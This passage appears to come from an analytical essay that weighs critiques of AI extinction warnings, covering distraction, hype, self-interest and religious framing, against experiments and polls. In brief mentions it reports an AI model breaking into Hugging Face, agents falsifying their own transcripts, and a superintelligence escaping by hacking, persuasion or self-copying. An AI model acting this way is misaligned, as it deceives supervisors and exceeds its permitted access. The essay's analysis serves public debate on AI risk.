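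Stilgoe's version of the distraction argument depends only on attention being limited and doesn't require anyone to be diverting it deliberately. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four of them on extinction, it has six left for everything else, however sincere its members are.

Swoboda and colleagues restated the distraction charge as an argument with two premises, that talk of existential risk has four particular effects and that these effects distract people from present harms. They found little support for either premise.

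| Claimed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' answer in 2025 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. | AI shares fell during the September 2026 warnings. |
| Executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | They were already powerful, and many other people signed the 2023 statement. | Executives signed a document on policing themselves in September 2026. |
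| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is limited evidence of this, and companies also respond to present failures. | The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026 because of future dangers. |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. | In 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk. |

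The answer about self-regulation looks weaker than it did in 2025. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, but The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he met several technology executives and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. This is close to what *Nature*'s editors feared. However, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in the same month, so alarm about extinction can also accompany proposals that the companies would strongly oppose.

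On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues reply that more attention to one risk need not mean less for another. They cite figures collected by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field had held steady or grown. But interest in AI as a whole grew enormously in those years, and work on present harms might have grown faster without competition from other risks. Institutions do sometimes choose one risk over another. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would focus on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. Other British regulators still deal with discrimination.

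### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with opening lines about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

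Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how much they would matter. If extinction headlines distract readers, the people who saw them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Effect of extinction headlines on the rating | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
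| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" means that chance could easily explain the difference once Hoes and Gilardi had corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. The only fall, of 0.42 points, just missed the usual threshold for significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people. In the June experiment, which asked about every kind of harm, respondents in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

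Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about the people who allocate money and time. Survey respondents can rate two risks equally highly, while editors and foundations have to divide limited space and money between them. The researchers also asked some participants to rank the risks or sign a petition, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings. They did not set out to study legislators, funders or journalists, and reading five headlines is very different from reading the news for years. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A better test of whether institutions are distracted would count hearings, grants and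 news reports on present harms before and after prominent warnings.

Public polls since the September warnings agree with the experiments. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that at the end of September 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The Pulse of NH reports that in October about two-thirds opposed building new data centres. Talk of extinction had not ended the opposition Lennard describes, even if executives hoped it would.

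Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that extinction stories have failed to produce lasting public pressure. They think people avoid the subject of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Most of the team work for campaigning or communications organisations, so they have a practical interest in the answer. Coxon's resignation attracted attention a year later, which shows that extinction can become news but not that public pressure on governments will last.

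### Who gains from the warnings

Lennard asks why three billionaires would warn about their own products, and points out that the people who profit from the AI boom would probably profit from spending on AI safety too. Ball suggests that alarm can become salesmanship, since a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) develops this suspicion into a theory. He distinguishes ordinary hype, which tends to end in disappointment when the product arrives, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Nobody can check such a promise, so investors keep paying. In his account, talk of existential risk lets technologists and venture capitalists present extreme risk-taking as a duty and themselves as the guardians of humanity's future. He draws on statements by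 leading figures in AI, which show how the story could serve their interests but not how much money it has raised. The theory does not fit *AI 2027* well, because that scenario's predictions have dates.

Some critics also suspect that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United States Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models. If a licence cost $10 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

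The effect depends on how legislators write the rule, however. The Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied mainly to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, and so would have spared most start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which is some evidence against the claim that large companies talk about catastrophe to obtain rules that favour them.

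Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that exaggerates the danger risks stricter regulation. Polls support the point about regulation. The Quinnipiac University Poll reports that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86 per cent want companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. But investors may react differently from voters, so a warning could still be good for business.

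Proof that someone had a self-interested motive for issuing a warning would be a reason to give it less weight, but would not refute it. For example, if executives would issue a warning nine times out of ten whether or not the danger was real, hearing one should leave a listener's estimate of the danger unchanged. An employee who loses money by speaking out might do so three times out of ten if the danger was real and once out of ten if it was not. Hearing that employee's warning should raise a listener's estimate from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, an interested party's warning gives no evidence of either danger or safety if it is equally likely in both cases.

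Many of the people who warn about AI work outside the industry, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, but they still have books to sell, donors to satisfy and reputations to defend. Their opponents have interests too, so a reader who ignored everyone with an interest would have very few people left to listen to. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for many of the years in which he dismissed the danger, and Nick Clegg, another critic whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, was then an executive there. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call for a six-month pause in 2023.

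In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball makes a complaint that is harder to answer, which is that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at his figure of 10 per cent. Anthropic's researchers know things about its models that outsiders do not, but any route to extinction also involves biology, weapons and government, on which they have no special authority. Interviewers should therefore ask them how extinction would happen as well as how likely they think it is.

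### Blaming the machine

Ball also thinks takeover stories put the blame in the wrong place. News reports said the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". He quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who noticed that the independent report on the incident called the agents "coordinators" and "recruiters" but gave the company no comparable role with duties.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) argues more generally that people outside an AI system set its purposes, and that describing the system as an independent agent diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use it. Grammar may encourage this mistake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in which ChatGPT "says" that Paris is the capital of France, where the verb presents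 a computer program as a speaker who means something.

Rehak is right that companies should answer for what their systems do, but he also claims that present AI systems cannot lie or manipulate anyone strategically because they have no internal state or model of other minds. That is hard to reconcile with the agents that falsified their own transcripts in July 2026. Even if lying is defined to require consciousness, a supervisor who relies on a falsified transcript will be misled. Freire and colleagues offer a more useful term, "agentic tool", for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people remain responsible for its aims, limits and use. The law treats dogs in much the same way, since an owner may have to pay for a bite even if nobody ordered it.

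Some critics conclude that governments should correct human failings, such as carelessness and malice, and need not spend much on studying takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. They accept that correcting such failings would reduce many serious risks. But if every accident counts as a human failing, the argument applies to all technology and doesn't identify what to correct. A company that wants to supervise its agents properly has to know how agents evade supervision, and learning this requires studying takeover scenarios.

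### Religion and the record of failed prophecies

Lennard hears "theological overtones" in the story that we are approaching a threshold with either destruction or salvation beyond it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who thought that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* makes the scholarly case for a resemblance to religion, but the resemblance is much stronger in some authors than in others. Kurzweil and Moravec offered their readers new bodies and a better world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such reward from the machines. They also want governments to prevent the event, whereas believers in the Last Judgment think it cannot be prevented.

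Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* makes a similar distinction between Christian millenarian movements, which expected Christ to create a permanent utopia, and modern prophets of technological doom, who expect only ruin. The essay dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years just after the First World War, when writers across the West began to worry that increasingly powerful weapons would end civilisation. Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* in the same period. Later generations feared nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and now many people fear AI. Civilisation has survived so far, and the essay asks why so many people are always convinced that it is about to end.

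Only some of the items on that list are failed predictions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. But the claim that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation hasn't been tested, because no nuclear war has broken out. Forecasts of severe warming mostly concern future years. Some writers of the 1920s and 1930s correctly foresaw the bombing of cities, although they overestimated what it would achieve.

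The prophecies that did fail are evidence about the people who make predictions. If every generation expects technology to destroy it, whether or not the danger is real, then the fact that many people expect it now is only weak evidence of danger. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next prophecy will come true. After *n* failures and no successes, that chance is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or about 8 per cent after ten failed prophecies and about 2 per cent after fifty. A 2 per cent chance of extinction would still be frightening, and the rule assumes that all the prophecies are of the same kind, which the two sides dispute.

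Predictions of extinction also differ from ordinary forecasts because nobody would be left to record a correct one. If a thousand planets each faced ten dangers in turn, and each danger had a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody on the planet, about 350 planets would survive all ten. Historians on every surviving planet would report ten false alarms, as would historians on a planet where all ten dangers were imaginary. A record of false alarms is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Famines and economic collapses leave survivors who can count the correct predictions, so the poor record of those predictions does justify some scepticism.

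Palladium accepts that the reasons for each prediction have to be judged separately. The history of failed prophecies can inform a reader's initial estimate of how likely a prediction is, but it cannot show that the argument about instrumental goals is mistaken or that a robot factory is impossible.

### How imagined futures influence policy

Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions adopt and expect science to deliver. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that such visions determine which policies seem possible. They compared one text each by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and Gebru's institute DAIR.

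| Text | The future it describes | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone. | A worldwide halt or strict international control |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Technology and free markets bring abundance. | As little regulation as possible |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* | Communities help design technology and can refuse it. | Sharing out power and rejecting harmful systems |

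A government that accepted MIRI's picture would concentrate on the few companies able to build the largest models. It might pay less attention to a welfare office that uses a simple program to decide who gets benefits. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer a pragmatic approach that doesn't commit a government to any one of these futures.

Their claim that all three camps treat the path of technology as fixed is less convincing. They themselves report that MIRI wants an "off switch" and that DAIR says people can reject AI systems, and neither position makes sense if the technology cannot be stopped. The sample is also small, with one text from each camp, and these texts show what advocates want rather than what governments do.

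Two of the studies they cite deal more directly with government policy. Bareis and Katzenbach examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four countries presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. They argue that this view reinforces itself, because governments invest on the strength of AI's promise and then need a return. The sense of inevitability seems to come more from hopes of progress than from fear of machine rule. Bakiner read 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that companies, campaigners and other groups described the problem quite differently. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, critics of present harms influenced the act, which deals mostly with such harms. The act, one of the world's most important AI laws, therefore gives little support to the claim that doomsday stories have crowded out every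 other concern.

If a story makes the future look inevitable, readers may overlook the points at which people could still choose. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer was not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues agree that choices made before anyone builds a superintelligence offer the best hope, but they argue that people could not stop one afterwards, because it would get past any barrier by hacking, persuading people or copying itself. That conclusion follows largely from how they define superintelligence, a weakness it shares with Warwick's argument, which defines intelligence as the power to dominate.

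They also doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, though OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026.

### How common the fear is

Fear of extinction by AI is now widespread in the United States, but the numbers depend heavily on the wording of the question. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a survey for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The majority reported in headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) includes those who saw a moderate risk;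 without them the figure is 37 per cent.

An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about several dangers, which can be compared with the three routes to machine dominance.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Americans who see a high risk | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Seizure, or misuse by people |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | Displacement |
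| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% | Drift |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% | Displacement, or rule by a few people |
| Humanity becomes extinct | 33% | Any of the three |

Almost twice as many people see a high risk of losing the ability to decide for themselves as see a high risk of extinction. The Pulse of NH reports that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents worry about losing this ability.

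Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Asked to choose in a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI harming people on its own, but even more worry about misuse. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten people wanted AI kept under human control in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

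The fear extends beyond the United States. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults from early November, in which 59 per cent called fears of losing control over AI definitely or probably justified. The share was 49 per cent among those under 30 and 68 per cent among those over 60. Films about killer robots are not aimed mainly at older people, so if stories cause the fear, they are probably not the only cause.

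The best evidence that stories change opinion is still an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi. Five headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi measured the change immediately, and it may have faded within days. The September 2026 warnings reached far more people, but measuring their effect would require answers given in August to the same questions, for comparison.

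A longer comparison suggests that people's concern depends as much on who they are as on the story they hear. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the figure was 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, so exposure alone cannot explain the difference. They may have read different news, or followed politicians who told them different things, as Sanders and Trump did in September.
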